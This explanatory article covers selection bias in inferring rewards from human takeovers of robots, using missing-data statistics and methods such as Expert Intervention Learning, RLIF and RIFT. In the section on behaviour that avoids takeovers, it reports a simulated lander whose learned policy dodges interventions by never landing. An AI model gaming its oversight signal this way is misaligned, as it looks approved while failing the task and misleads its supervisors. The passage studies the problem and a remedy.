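# Selection bias in reward inference from human interventions

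## Takeovers, reward inference and missing data

Selection bias in reward inference from human interventions is a systematic error that can arise when a learning system infers what people want from the moments when they take control of a machine. Many robots and software agents run under a supervisor who can override them, and engineers use the overrides as evidence of the supervisor's preferences. Because a supervisor usually takes over when something looks wrong, these moments differ from the far more numerous ones without a correction, and a reward estimated from the corrections alone mostly reflects the machine's worse behaviour. Statisticians have studied the same problem since the 1970s as one of missing data, for instance in opinion polls that people with weak views tend to skip.

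### One episode and its record

In an invented example, a kitchen robot carries a full cup from the counter to the table while a supervisor stands by with a joystick. The supervisor does nothing for several seconds while the robot crosses open floor. When the robot starts to move the cup over an open laptop, the supervisor grabs the joystick, steers the cup round the laptop and lets go once the way is clear. *MEREQ* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for inferring rewards from such episodes, similarly describes the human as continuing the task until comfortable disengaging.

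The moment at which the supervisor chooses to seize control is a takeover, which most of the literature calls an intervention. A moment at which the supervisor could have taken over and did not is a non-intervention. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, a model of when and how people intervene, log four things at every timestep: the state, the robot's action, the human's action and the state that follows. The human's action is undefined wherever nobody took over. With an explicit takeover indicator, and a score that the kitchen supervisor gives after each takeover, a stretch of the robot's log might look like this (all entries invented):

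| State | Robot's action | Takeover | Human's action | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full cup, open floor | Straight on | 0 | none | none |
| Full cup, near the table's edge | Straight on | 0 | none | none |
| Full cup, laptop ahead | Straight on | 1 | Steer left | 6 |
| Full cup, laptop behind | Straight on | 0 | none | none |

Some datasets also include the robot's unexecuted plans. *Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) uses 876 corrections from 120 users, each recorded with the path the robot had planned. A learner can then compare the plan with the correction that replaced it, but only for episodes in which somebody intervened.

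Training procedures often widen the gap. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (Cai, Peng and Zhou, 2025) describes the basic algorithm for learning from takeovers, which stores human-controlled and robot-controlled steps separately. The training step imitates the human-controlled steps and doesn't use the others.

### Who decides when control changes hands

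A takeover in this sense is the supervisor's own decision. Roboticists call such systems human-gated and contrast them with robot-gated systems, in which the machine asks for help. Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BlenDAgger*, give the equation behind HG-DAgger, a common human-gated method:

executed action = g × (human's action) + (1 − g) × (robot's action)

Here g is 1 when the supervisor chooses to intervene and 0 otherwise. In a robot-gated system, the machine computes g itself, typically setting it to 1 to request help when its estimated uncertainty passes a threshold. Human and robot gates select different moments. In a driving simulation by Cai and colleagues, the uncertainty estimate triggered no request for help when the human wanted to step in because the car ahead had turned sharply, but it did trigger one on a curve that the agent was handling well.

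The difference is large for a statistician because a robot-gated query follows a written rule computed from logged quantities, so an analyst can reproduce exactly why one moment drew a query and another did not. The human's rule is unknown. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) splits its model of the supervisor into a gate, which gives the probability of intervening at a given moment, and a policy, which gives the correction. Most reward inference concentrates on the policy, but selection bias comes from the gate, or takeover rule.

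Whether the human's choice of when to intervene counts as exogenous depends on the field. *UniIntervene* (2026), a system that automates the decision to intervene, describes this choice as exogenous, meaning that it comes from outside the learning system. An economist would call it endogenous, because it depends on how badly the machine is doing, which is the quantity under study.

### From corrections to a reward

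A reward function scores states and actions by how much the human wants them. An action value, Q(s, a), is the total reward expected after taking action a in state s, so it includes consequences that the immediate reward leaves out. Korkmaz and Bıyık illustrate this with a robot moving quickly toward a jar at the edge of a countertop. The motion is the same whether the jar is glass or plastic, but if it is glass, the action value is much lower and a watching human is more likely to intervene.

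To get from behaviour to values, a learner needs some assumption about how values produce behaviour. The usual one is noisy rationality, or the Boltzmann model, under which people choose an action with probability proportional to the exponential of its value:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. With two actions worth 2 and 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time. Widen the gap from 1 to 3 and the figure rises to 95%, so costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. The assumption carries a good deal of weight. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) proves that arbitrarily small errors in the assumed model of the human can produce large errors in the inferred reward, although in its experiments the reward error fell consistently as the assumed model came closer to the true behaviour.

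Inverse reinforcement learning uses the assumption in reverse, to infer reward from behaviour. In the version that Chen and colleagues start from, the reward is a weighted sum of features, which for the kitchen robot might be speed, tilt and distance from electronics. The learner guesses a set of weights, computes the feature totals that a noisily rational person with those weights would produce, and compares them with the totals from the human's actual behaviour. It then adjusts the weights until the totals match. Their baseline takes the human's behaviour to be only the segments in which the human held the controls. Their full method also counts part of the robot's undisturbed driving as good enough, which is one of several competing ways to interpret the absence of a takeover.

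Even perfect data would not fully determine the reward, because choices depend only on differences in value. A constant added to every action value in a state cancels out of the Boltzmann formula. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2025) obtains a single reward only after imposing a normalization, a convention that fixes such constants. This ambiguity would remain even if the supervisor corrected the robot at every moment, so it is separate from the selection problem. The kitchen example avoids it by having the supervisor score the robot directly.

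### The quantity of interest

The kitchen supervisor scores the shortfall, which is how much worse the robot's behaviour is than what the supervisor wants, from 0 (exactly as wanted) to 10. A high shortfall means a low reward. In terms of action values, the shortfall represents the difference in value between the action the supervisor would have taken and the one the robot took.

Suppose the true shortfall averages 4.0 over all moments, with a standard deviation of 1. Takeovers cover 16% of moments, and under a particular takeover rule the scores there average 5.22. The other 84% of moments, which the supervisor never scores, average 3.77. These figures are invented, as is the robot, but the takeover rate is plausible. In a pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, in which eight people supervised a simulated robot arm, roughly 40,000 of 200,000 recorded steps were interventions.

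The target is the mean over every moment the robot meets:

mean shortfall = 0.16 × (mean at takeovers) + 0.84 × (mean at non-interventions)

With the true values this gives 0.16 × 5.22 + 0.84 × 3.77 = 4.0. The log supplies every number in this sum except 3.77. A learner that averages its scores reports 5.22, which is more than a standard deviation too high. Collecting more takeovers of the same kind makes this estimate more precise without reducing its bias. The target has to be the overall mean because the learned reward will steer the robot everywhere, including on the open floor, where nobody corrected it.

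This case is harder than many textbook ones because so many scores are missing. *Nonignorable missing data*, a textbook section on values whose chance of being missing depends on the values themselves, gives a blood-pressure example in which low readings are the most likely to be missing. The missing readings average 138.6 mmHg and the observed ones 151.6, but the observed mean is only 1.6 above the true mean of 150 because about 88% of the readings are present. For the kitchen robot, the proportions are nearly reversed, and most scores are missing.

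*Missing data in ecology* (Dumelle, Trangucci and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes missing values that exist from those that could not exist, such as the nitrogen level in the surface water of a wetland that has no surface water. When the supervisor does not intervene, the robot still carries the cup well or badly, so a shortfall exists but is not in the log. While the supervisor is steering, the robot is not acting, so it has no shortfall. "Every moment" therefore means every moment at which the robot is in control, up to and including the one that prompts the takeover.

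### Rubin's three kinds of missing data

Whether an analyst can recover 4.0 from 5.22 depends on why the scores are missing. The standard classification goes back to Rubin (1976), who asked in *Inference and Missing Data* when it is safe to ignore the process that causes data to be missing. Here Y is the shortfall, X is everything the log records about a moment, and D is the takeover indicator.

Scores are *missing completely at random* if the chance of a takeover is the same at every moment, whatever X and Y are. This would hold if the supervisor took over whenever a randomly set kitchen timer rang. The average score would then settle at 4.0, and the only cost of the missing scores would be a smaller sample. (Rubin's 1976 paper did not use this term, as Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013), in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?*, point out; it spoke of data "observed at random".)

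Scores are *missing at random* if the chance of a takeover depends on X but, once X is fixed, not on Y: P(D = 1 | X, Y) = P(D = 1 | X). The name is misleading, since the takeovers can follow a strong pattern. For example, suppose a supervisor who is nervous about glass takes over more often when the cup is glass, however well the robot is carrying it, and a camera logs the material of each cup. The raw average score is wrong if the robot also handles glass worse. Averaging the glass and plastic moments separately, then weighting each average by that material's share of all moments, corrects the error.

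Scores are *missing not at random* if the chance of a takeover still depends on Y after X is fixed. For example, the supervisor takes over because the cup is visibly starting to slip in the gripper, but no sensor registers the slip. Two moments with identical log entries can then have different chances of a takeover because the task is going worse in one of them. Reweighting by logged features cannot correct for this difference. The takeovers in the kitchen example are assumed to be of this kind.

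One reasonable objection to that assumption is that, in the standard formalism, a reward depends only on the state and the action. If the log held the complete state, the shortfall would be a function of logged quantities, and the scores would be missing at random. Real logs are probably far from complete, and some of what they omit concerns the supervisor. For example, a person in a fussy mood scores more harshly and also takes over sooner. Even with a complete log, reweighting in practice needs some scores from every kind of state, and a supervisor who never takes over on open floor provides none from there.

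Under Rubin's result, ignoring the missingness process is appropriate for inference from the likelihood (the probability of the data under each candidate value of the unknowns) if the data are missing at random and the parameters of that process are "distinct" from the parameters of interest. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model they are not distinct, because the probability of a takeover depends on the action values the learner is trying to find. This suggests, though neither source says so, that a learner that ignores the timing of takeovers discards information about the reward even when it avoids bias.

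You cannot tell from the log which of the three kinds of missing data it contains. Dumelle and colleagues call assumptions about the mechanism hard, if not impossible, to evaluate directly. In the kitchen example, 16% of moments are scored, with an average of 5.22. That log fits a robot whose unscored moments average 3.77, but it fits equally well a robot that is just as bad all the time and a supervisor who looks up at random.

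### How much direct work exists

Applying missing-data statistics to learning from takeovers is largely a proposal. No published paper appears to apply selection models, pattern-mixture models or bounds, the main tools for data missing not at random, to a reward inferred from takeovers. One related paper, *Off-Policy Evaluation for Missingness-Aware Policies in MDPs* (Wei, Qu and Miao, 2026), studies health care and marketing logs in which the chance of recording a reward depends on the reward itself, as when patients with worsening symptoms skip their questionnaires. It recovers the missing rewards from the next state, assuming that, given the current state, action and reward, the next state is independent of whether the reward was recorded. That assumption looks unsafe for takeovers, because a takeover replaces the robot's action with the human's and so changes the next state directly.

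*Off-Policy Evaluation Under Nonignorable Missing Data* (2025) addresses a similar problem and acknowledges that the missingness mechanism is difficult to justify without subject-matter knowledge. *Decision Support under Prediction-Induced Censoring* (2026) uses the inverse Mills ratio, a correction term from selection models, to build a substitute reward when true demand is hidden. In that setting, the system's own earlier decision hides demand, rather than a person's choice.

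Research on reward learning has studied related problems. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines what goes wrong when a robot infers rewards using a wrong assumption about which feedback the human could have given. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) trains a reward model on the heart reactions that users of the Meta AI chatbot can choose to add to a reply. It labels replies with a reaction 1 and those without one 0, so a delighted user who doesn't react and an annoyed user who gives up produce the same label.

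## What non-intervention can mean

When the supervisor leaves the joystick alone, the kitchen robot's log shows a 0 in the takeover column and no score. A learner can interpret that 0 as approval, meaning that the supervisor watched the robot and found its behaviour good enough. It can also treat the score as censored. If the supervisor takes over whenever the shortfall passes some threshold, the learner can infer from a non-intervention that the shortfall was below the threshold, but not how far below. Or it can treat the 0 as missing feedback, in which case the shortfall could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

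If a learner treats every non-intervention as approval and records a shortfall of 0, its estimate of the mean shortfall is 0.16 × 5.22 + 0.84 × 0 = 0.84, when the true value is 4.0. This error is larger than the one from averaging only the takeovers. It is also more dangerous, because underestimating the shortfall makes a mediocre robot look nearly perfect.

### Four supervisors who do nothing

The approval and censoring readings both assume that the supervisor is watching, can reach the controls in time, and acts as soon as the behaviour becomes unacceptable. Suppose the kitchen supervisor finds any shortfall above 5 unacceptable. The table shows how well each reading holds in four invented cases of non-intervention.

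| What the supervisor is doing | True shortfall | Approval | Censoring at 5 | Missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching, content with the robot | 2 | Correct | Correct | Safe, but wastes a verdict |
| Looking at a phone | 7 | False | False | Correct |
| Waiting to see whether the robot recovers | 6 | False | False | Safe, but wastes a provisional verdict |
| Running for the joystick, too late | 9 | False | False | Correct, and a very bad score is missing |

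A supervisor distracted by a phone biases reward inference least if the glances away are unrelated to the robot's behaviour, since the unwatched moments are then a fair sample of all moments. That assumption seems optimistic, because people probably look away more when they trust the robot, and their trust depends on how well it has been performing.

A supervisor who waits to see whether to intervene is judging the next few seconds more than the present moment. This may be common, since takeovers in the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues tended to follow a stretch of stalled progress rather than a single bad action.

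The case where the supervisor arrives too late to intervene is the hardest to handle statistically. Most models of takeovers assume that the probability of a takeover rises steadily with the shortfall. If the worst failures are also the fastest, the probability rises and then falls, and some of the largest shortfalls end up among the non-interventions.

A robot that interprets the phone or the late run as approval has misjudged which options the human had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* illustrates this error with a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger one. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that the shopper prefers flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. In one of the paper's simulations, the human considered only routes that ended at a goal square, but the robot assumed the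 human had also considered and rejected a route that avoided lava and never reached the goal. This assumption alone led the robot to infer a badly mistaken reward and behave poorly. The median loss from such errors was zero in randomized simulations, so they are often harmless, although they can occasionally be disastrous.

### Censoring and selection

Strictly, censoring means that an outcome's own size determines whether anyone observes it. For example, the supervisor takes over if and only if the shortfall exceeds a fixed limit. Under selection, the decision to take over depends on something correlated with the outcome. For the kitchen supervisor, this might be an overall impression of the robot, which also varies with the supervisor's mood, attention and view of the cup. People often use both terms loosely for any process that hides values.

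A fixed limit and a selection rule produce different average shortfalls even at the same takeover rate. If the shortfall follows a normal distribution with mean 4 and standard deviation 1, a supervisor with a fixed limit would take over 16% of the time if the limit were about 5. The average shortfall would then be 5.52 at takeovers and 3.71 at non-interventions, where it is unseen. The running example has averages of 5.22 and 3.77 because it uses a selection rule, with a correlation of 0.8 between the shortfall and the supervisor's inclination to take over. Under this rule, about 7% of non-interventions have a shortfall above 5, and nearly four in ten takeovers have a shortfall below 5.

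A log can therefore refute strict censoring. For example, one takeover at a score of 4 rules out a fixed limit of 5. But a log with no takeovers below 5 doesn't confirm strict censoring, because the supervisor may still have failed to take over at many moments above 5.

### Approval as a constraint

In *Learning from Interventions*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020) argue that a non-intervention carries information about the state, the action or both. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, starts from a "good-enough" region of state-action pairs that the expert will tolerate. The expert leaves the robot alone while it stays inside this region, even if the expert would have acted differently, and takes over to steer it back as soon as it leaves.

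The longer account by Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, sets out the training procedure. The robot drives until the expert takes over, which yields a segment of robot control followed by a segment of human control. The learner labels the early part of the robot's segment good and the last fraction of it bad, since the trouble usually began before the expert reacted. It can also label the first part of the human's segment bad, because the expert inherits a poor position. The learner then fits a score Q(s, a) to these labels. Q is a cost here, so lower is better, and it should satisfy three constraints:

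- Q(s, a) ≤ B for pairs with a good label
- Q(s, a) > B for pairs with a bad label
- Q(s, human's action) < Q(s, any other action) wherever the human was in control

The threshold B is the boundary of the good-enough region. Only its position relative to the scores matters, so the experiments set it to 0. No score function is likely to satisfy every constraint, so the learner minimizes the total size of the violations. The robot then drives again, choosing the lowest-cost action, and the learner adds the new data to the old for the next round.

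Q ≤ B is a censoring constraint, although the method describes it in terms of approval. It places a good pair below the threshold but doesn't determine how far below. Spencer and colleagues say they want the boundary of the good-enough region, not the full value function, because a robot that stays inside that boundary needs no more takeovers. The boundary isn't enough to determine the kitchen robot's mean shortfall. The unknown 3.77 is an average over moments that are mostly inside the boundary, where the constraints can't distinguish an excellent robot from a barely tolerable one.

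Using non-interventions made driving smoother in tests on a one-tenth-scale car. The comparison method, HG-DAgger, trains only on the human's segments. It learned to take a sharp corner without collisions from 560 samples in total, against 1,120 for Expert Intervention Learning, but it weaved jerkily because its training data consisted largely of abrupt recoveries. Its jerkiness score was 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for Expert Intervention Learning and 0.0114 for the human driver. Training on corrections alone can have worse results, as a counterexample in the paper shows. A robot can imitate every recovery perfectly and still drive into the same trouble each time, because nothing in its training discourages it from getting into situations that require recovery.

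Labelling the last steps before a takeover as bad partly corrects for a supervisor who waits before intervening. In the car experiments, the label covered the last 15 steps, about three metres of driving, which the researchers matched to the car's planning horizon. If a supervisor waits longer than that, the scheme labels some bad steps as good. It doesn't correct for a supervisor who arrives too late to intervene. An episode without a takeover has no steps labelled bad, so a spill that nobody managed to prevent would count as good.

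Spencer and colleagues also tested an inconsistent expert. In a simulated car-racing game, they replaced the human with a neural network that often gave very different scores to states that looked alike, so some bad states were labeled good and some good states bad. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned quickly at first and then plateaued. The researchers suggest a novice human might have a similar effect. By contrast, the human in the car experiments had trained to intervene at about the same level of danger every time, which is close to the ideal case for a threshold.

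A separate simulation varied the expert's threshold for intervening. A very strict expert took over so often that the robot saw few of its own mistakes, and a very lenient one gave it almost nothing to learn from. Intermediate thresholds gave the best results. The experiment did not address a further problem for reward inference, which is that a lenient supervisor and a strict one watching the same robot produce different sets of "good" behaviour from the same underlying shortfalls.

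### Takeovers as penalties

*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) discards the threshold and uses the takeover itself as the reward signal. The robot gets −1 for the step just before a takeover and 0 for every other step. It is then trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, so actions that tend to lead to a takeover some steps later lose value too. The motivating example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. Imitating the driver would teach the car to brake hard, whereas penalizing the takeover teaches it to avoid the situations that require hard braking.

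This removes the need for the human's corrections to be good, but it relies more on their timing, because the human must be more likely to take over when the robot acts badly. To test how much the timing matters, Luo and colleagues simulated two kinds of supervisor. One took over at random. The other took over with a probability of about 95% when the expert's action scored higher than the robot's by more than a set margin on a reference value function, and about 5% otherwise.

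| Task | Value-based takeovers | Random takeovers |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating a pen with a robotic hand (success rate, %) | 78 | 35 |
| Two-legged walker (normalized score) | 104 | 67 |
| Hopping robot (normalized score) | 109 | 91 |

These figures average over experts of different skill, but the effect of timing varied greatly between experts. On the walker task, random takeovers by the strongest expert gave a score of 107, compared with 109 for well-timed ones. With the weakest expert, random takeovers gave 19 and well-timed ones 103. This is probably because the learner also trains on the human's own steps, which never carry the penalty, so it moves toward the expert's behaviour whatever the timing, which helps only if the expert is good.

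Another experiment tested skill at the task separately from skill at judging the robot. A weak walker expert who judged the robot with an accurate value function produced a score of 103, while a strong expert with a poor value function produced 79, with a very wide spread between runs. For this algorithm, knowing when to take over seems to matter more than knowing what to do next. The method also worked with a real supervisor, training a robot arm to insert a tightly fitting peg with a 100% success rate after six rounds.

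Luo and colleagues prove a guarantee that includes the supervisor's tolerance. The learned policy's loss, relative to the best possible policy, is at most

(smaller of the expert's and the reference policy's losses) + δε / (1 − γ)

where δ is the margin that the supervisor lets pass, ε is a measure of how often the learned policy departs from those two policies, and γ is the discount applied to future rewards. A more tolerant supervisor makes the guarantee weaker. The proof also assumes that the supervisor applies the margin everywhere, with the same error rate in every state. That excludes a supervisor who is strict near the laptop and relaxed on the open floor, or who cannot reach the joystick in time.

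In missing-data terms, the 0 is the crudest form of the approval reading, because a flawless step, a mediocre one and a terrible one that nobody saw all earn the same reward. Luo and colleagues need the reward only to produce good behaviour, and in their tests it often did. But if the reward is used to estimate what the supervisor wants, it reflects how often takeovers happen, which depends on the supervisor as well as the robot.

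### Behaviour that avoids takeovers without doing the task

Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, identify when this difference matters. They describe a policy by the share of time it spends on each state-action pair, with later steps discounted. Each policy is then a point in a space with one dimension per pair, and the points that some policy can achieve fill a polytope, a many-sided solid with flat faces. If φ(s, a) is the probability of a takeover at a given pair and d(s, a) is the policy's share of time there, its overall takeover rate is

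I(d) = Σ d(s, a) φ(s, a)

The takeover rate is a weighted sum, so the policies that minimize it form a face of the polytope, which may be a corner, an edge or a large flat side. If the supervisor takes over whenever the robot departs from the best action, the face is a single point, the best policy. If the supervisor takes over only to prevent a single disaster, the face is very large, and a robot that only avoids takeovers could end up with any policy on it.

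The informativeness of the takeovers depends on how much the true reward r* varies across the face:

largest value of Σ (d(s, a) − d′(s, a)) r*(s, a), over all pairs of policies d and d′ on the face

Policies that minimize takeovers are all nearly equally good when this value is small, but a large value means that some are much better than others and the takeovers do not show which. The learner cannot compute the value without already knowing r*. Pronovost and colleagues also prove that if the face contains more than one point, any rule for picking a policy from it will pick a suboptimal one for some reward function. Different rewards fit the same record of takeovers and non-interventions, so this is an identification problem like those studied in missing-data statistics.

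In their demonstration, a supervisor stops a simulated lunar lander when it descends too fast near the ground. RLIF finds a policy that avoids interventions by staying away from the ground. The craft never lands, but the lack of interventions makes every step look approved. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, similarly warns that fewer interventions need not mean improvement if failures increase.

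The proposed remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), keeps the penalty for takeovers and adds a cost for straying from a prior policy, which usually comes from imitating demonstrations. When the weight on this extra cost is very small, the takeovers determine the face and the prior picks a point on it. In the standard lander test, RIFT succeeded in 99% of landings and RLIF in 62%. Pronovost and colleagues then made the simulated supervisor less reliable:

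| Supervisor | RLIF success | RIFT success |
|---|---|---|
| Takes over 32 steps late | 1% | 99% |
| Misses 90% of the steps that call for a takeover | 45% | 99% |
| Misses 99% of such steps | 20% | 95% |
| Takes over needlessly in 99% of episodes | 59% | 61% |

The late supervisor resembles the one who waits, and the one who misses steps resembles the one with the phone. The results, which come from simulations without human supervisors, look reassuring for both cases but don't extend to the supervisor who arrives too late. Missed takeovers happen at random in the simulations, which in effect makes the −1 penalty weaker without changing its pattern. And if an episode ends before a late takeover arrives, the simulation adds the takeover at the last step, so the worst failures are always penalized.

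RIFT's advantage also comes from information outside the takeovers. When the researchers built a prior policy from the takeover signal alone, it succeeded in nearly half of its landings, and RIFT barely improved on it. The kitchen robot's result of 3.77 depended on outside information too.

### Doing nothing as a choice

So far each method has treated a non-intervention as a yes-or-no fact. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat it as a noisy choice, using the Boltzmann model. A person watching a robot with an off switch chooses between switching it off, which leaves it where it is, and doing nothing, which lets it carry on. The probability of doing nothing is

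exp(β × reward of carrying on) / [exp(β × reward of carrying on) + exp(β × reward of stopping)]

where β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. On this view a non-intervention is evidence of a certain strength, and the strength depends on what an attentive person would have done.

Inattention quickly weakens that evidence. In an invented example with β = 1, one hypothesis about the kitchen robot is that carrying on is 3 points better than stopping, and the other is that it is 1 point worse. An attentive supervisor does nothing with probability 0.95 under the first hypothesis and 0.27 under the second, so a single non-intervention multiplies the odds of the first hypothesis by about 3.5. If there is an even chance that the supervisor is looking at a phone, and so would not intervene, the factor falls to about 1.5.

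Ten independent non-interventions by an attentive supervisor would multiply the odds by about 300,000. But if there is an even chance that the supervisor was on the phone for all ten, the factor is only about 1.6, because ten moments that may all have gone unwatched provide little more evidence than one. Logs record many steps per second, so a learner that treats each step as a fresh approval can become extremely confident from a single period when the supervisor was looking away.

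Jeon and colleagues extend the idea to cases where people can choose between several kinds of feedback. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path also reveals something about the corrections. In their simulated grid, a robot heads for a goal near a patch of lava. In one layout every available correction runs through the lava, so switching off is the best choice, and a learner that takes the alternatives into account assigns a higher probability to lava being bad. In another layout the human corrects the robot instead of switching it off, which is evidence that reaching the goal matters. The learner that used the choice of feedback type had lower losses than one that ignored it, as long as the simulated human chose between types with some care. When the human chose at random, the two learners did equally well.

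A learner interpreting takeovers should therefore know what else the supervisor could have done. A kitchen supervisor who can call out "slower" will save the joystick for serious trouble, so not taking over is weaker evidence of approval than it would be if the joystick were the only option. The purpose of a takeover also matters. *Physical AI* recommends that logs separate protective withdrawals, which get the robot out of danger, from demonstrations of how to recover the task.

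People may weigh the robot's reward against their own effort, which Jeon and colleagues mention but leave out of their experiments. If walking to the joystick is a nuisance, a non-intervention may only show that the robot's shortfall was too small to justify the effort. People also differ in what they mean by silence. *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* reports user studies in which trainers followed various strategies, and notes that some use a lack of feedback to signal that an action was correct or incorrect. Its algorithms learn faster by interpreting silence according to the trainer's strategy.

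### A missingness flag that is also a measurement

A supervisor decides whether to take over by comparing the robot's behaviour with what they want. The takeover indicator therefore marks which moments have scores and is also a crude measurement of the shortfall that those scores describe. Korkmaz and Bıyık's MILE uses it as such a measurement. By contrast, a blank answer to a survey's income question mainly shows that the answer is missing. It may carry some information, because rich people may skip the question more often, but people also skip it because they are busy or find it intrusive, and few intend the blank as a statement about their income.

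The takeover rate can be enough to recover the mean shortfall, even without any scores. Suppose the kitchen supervisor took over exactly when the shortfall exceeded 5, and the shortfall is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. In any normal distribution, 16% of values lie more than 0.99 standard deviations above the mean, so a 16% takeover rate implies a mean of 5 − 0.99, or about 4.0, which is the correct value.

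This estimate depends entirely on knowing the takeover rule. If the supervisor's limit is 6, the same 16% implies a mean of 5.0. If the limit is 5 but the supervisor watches only half of the time, at random, then 32% of the watched moments draw a takeover, and the mean is about 4.5. The scores at takeover can help to separate these supervisors, since one with a limit of 6 would never take over at a score below 6. Inattention is harder to detect because the scores at takeover would average 5.65 for the half-attentive supervisor and 5.52 for the fully attentive one, and even that small difference depends on assuming that scores follow a normal curve.

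## When people take over

In the kitchen example, the takeover rate could replace the missing scores only because the supervisor's rule was given. Nobody has measured a real supervisor's rule nearly that precisely. A few small robot studies and some much larger logs from software agents suggest that people react to how a task has been going over time, and that the point at which they step in varies greatly from person to person.

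### Stalled progress

The most detailed data come from the pilot study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. Its eight participants, who already knew how to operate robots remotely, each supervised the simulated arm as it learned three pick-and-place and assembly tasks, for 24 training runs in all. They watched two camera views and could take control at any time with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller for moving objects in three dimensions.

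The researchers trained a separate, near-optimal controller for every task and used its value function V*(s) to judge each moment. In these tasks, V*(s) reflects how many steps remain until success. They first compared the value of the robot's action with the value of the best action in the same state, and the ratio was nearly identical at takeovers and at other moments. Progress over the previous k steps, V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}), distinguished takeovers from other moments much better, because takeovers tended to follow a plateau or a drop in value.

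The researchers conclude that the takeover rule is non-Markovian, meaning that it depends on recent history as well as on the current state and action. Their model of it has two probabilities:

P(takeover at t) = α if V*(s_t) − V*(s_{t−k}) < δ, and β otherwise

The robot counts as stalled when its progress falls below δ. The researchers tried windows of 1 to 32 steps and values of δ from −0.5 to 0.5, and kept the pair that best predicted human takeovers. They used the same pair for all participants and tasks.

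This result doesn't mean that people ignore how badly the robot is acting. If a task has no randomness and gives a reward only at the end, the shortfall of a single action is V*(s_t) − γV*(s_{t+1}), where γ is the discount on future rewards. Rearranging gives

V*(s_{t+1}) − V*(s_t) = (1 − γ)V*(s_{t+1}) − shortfall at t

Progress over k steps equals a small steady gain minus the total shortfall in those steps. This implies that a stall is largely an accumulation of shortfalls, though Teegavarapu and colleagues don't make this connection. One clumsy action may lose only a step or two, which hardly changes the value, but thirty in a row add up to a large loss.

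The instructions may also have influenced the finding. The researchers introduced participants to an intervention protocol beforehand, and they describe the participants as stepping in when the robot's behaviour seemed unsuccessful or its progress insufficient. If the protocol used similar words, the participants were partly following instructions.

On data held back from the fitting, the progress rule beat its rivals but still predicted individual takeovers poorly:

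| Rule for predicting a takeover | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stalled progress | 17.5% | 60.6% |
| Low value of the current action | 11.4% | 44.9% |
| Random, at the human takeover rate | 8.4% | 8.4% |

Precision is the share of predicted takeovers that happened, and recall is the share of actual takeovers that the rule predicted. The random rule's precision implies that about 8.4% of the test moments were takeovers. If the progress rule flags every stalled moment, then people took over at 17.5% of stalled moments and about 4.6% of the others. Takeovers were therefore nearly four times as likely at stalled moments, but most stalled moments had no takeover, and about four in ten takeovers happened when progress had not stalled.

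Teegavarapu and colleagues put more weight on a different test. Four people supervised six learning algorithms on two tasks, and the researchers ranked the algorithms by final success rate. A simulated supervisor that followed the progress rule produced the same ranking, a rank correlation of 1.0. Six algorithms have 720 possible orderings, so a perfect match is unlikely to be luck. But the test is coarse, because swapping two neighbours in the ranking would lower the correlation only to 0.94. Two of the six algorithms also failed to learn within the time allowed, so their order may rest on small differences. A simulated supervisor could also rank algorithms correctly while being wrong about how the chance of a takeover changes with the shortfall. Correcting for selection requires knowing that relationship, and the prediction figures are better evidence about it than the ranking.

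The study also found that the human's action had a higher value than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections. On average, the participants' actions during takeovers implied a route to the goal 3.16 times as long as the best one, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. About 30% of the segments under human control left the robot further from success than before. Some of this may reflect a difference in strategy, such as grasping an object from the other side, and the value function measures only speed to success. Still, by this measure, a learner that assumes every correction improves on the robot's action would often be wrong.

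### Accumulated error and late takeovers

Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026), in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, start from accumulation directly. They assume that the supervisor keeps a running total of the machine's errors over the last w steps and takes over when the total exceeds a tolerance:

takeover at t if c(s_{t−w}, a_{t−w}) + … + c(s_t, a_t) > tolerance

where c is the supervisor's private measure of how bad an action is. A high tolerance delays the takeover, although one critical error can still trigger it at once.

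Suppose the kitchen supervisor adds up the shortfall over the last five moments and takes over when the total exceeds 20. If the robot carries the cup with a steady shortfall of 4.5, the total reaches 22.5 and the supervisor takes over. If the last five shortfalls are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 9, the total is 17 and the supervisor does nothing. The log then contains a takeover at 4.5 and a non-intervention at 9, even though the supervisor is attentive and perfectly consistent. An analyst who models takeovers moment by moment would see only noise. Including the recent history among the recorded features X would be better. The kitchen example also assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the current shortfall and the inclination to take over, which may be too high for such a supervisor.

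In this account, tolerance rises with trust, because a supervisor who trusts the machine expects it to recover from small mistakes. Zhu and colleagues assume this rather than show it, since they gave their experts a target tolerance for each drive and raised it as the car improved. But the experts also intervened late without being told to. Some failed to react in time, some waited to see whether the car would recover, and some took control too late to prevent a crash.

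After each takeover, the expert reported the actual tolerance on a four-point scale. A 1 meant a minor mistake, such as a slight slowdown, and a 2 meant a significant one, such as an error that would cause a crash within ten steps. A 3 meant failure was imminent, and a 4 meant the car had already crashed or was beyond rescue. These ratings measure how bad the situation had become as much as how patient the expert was, so they resemble the kitchen supervisor's scores.

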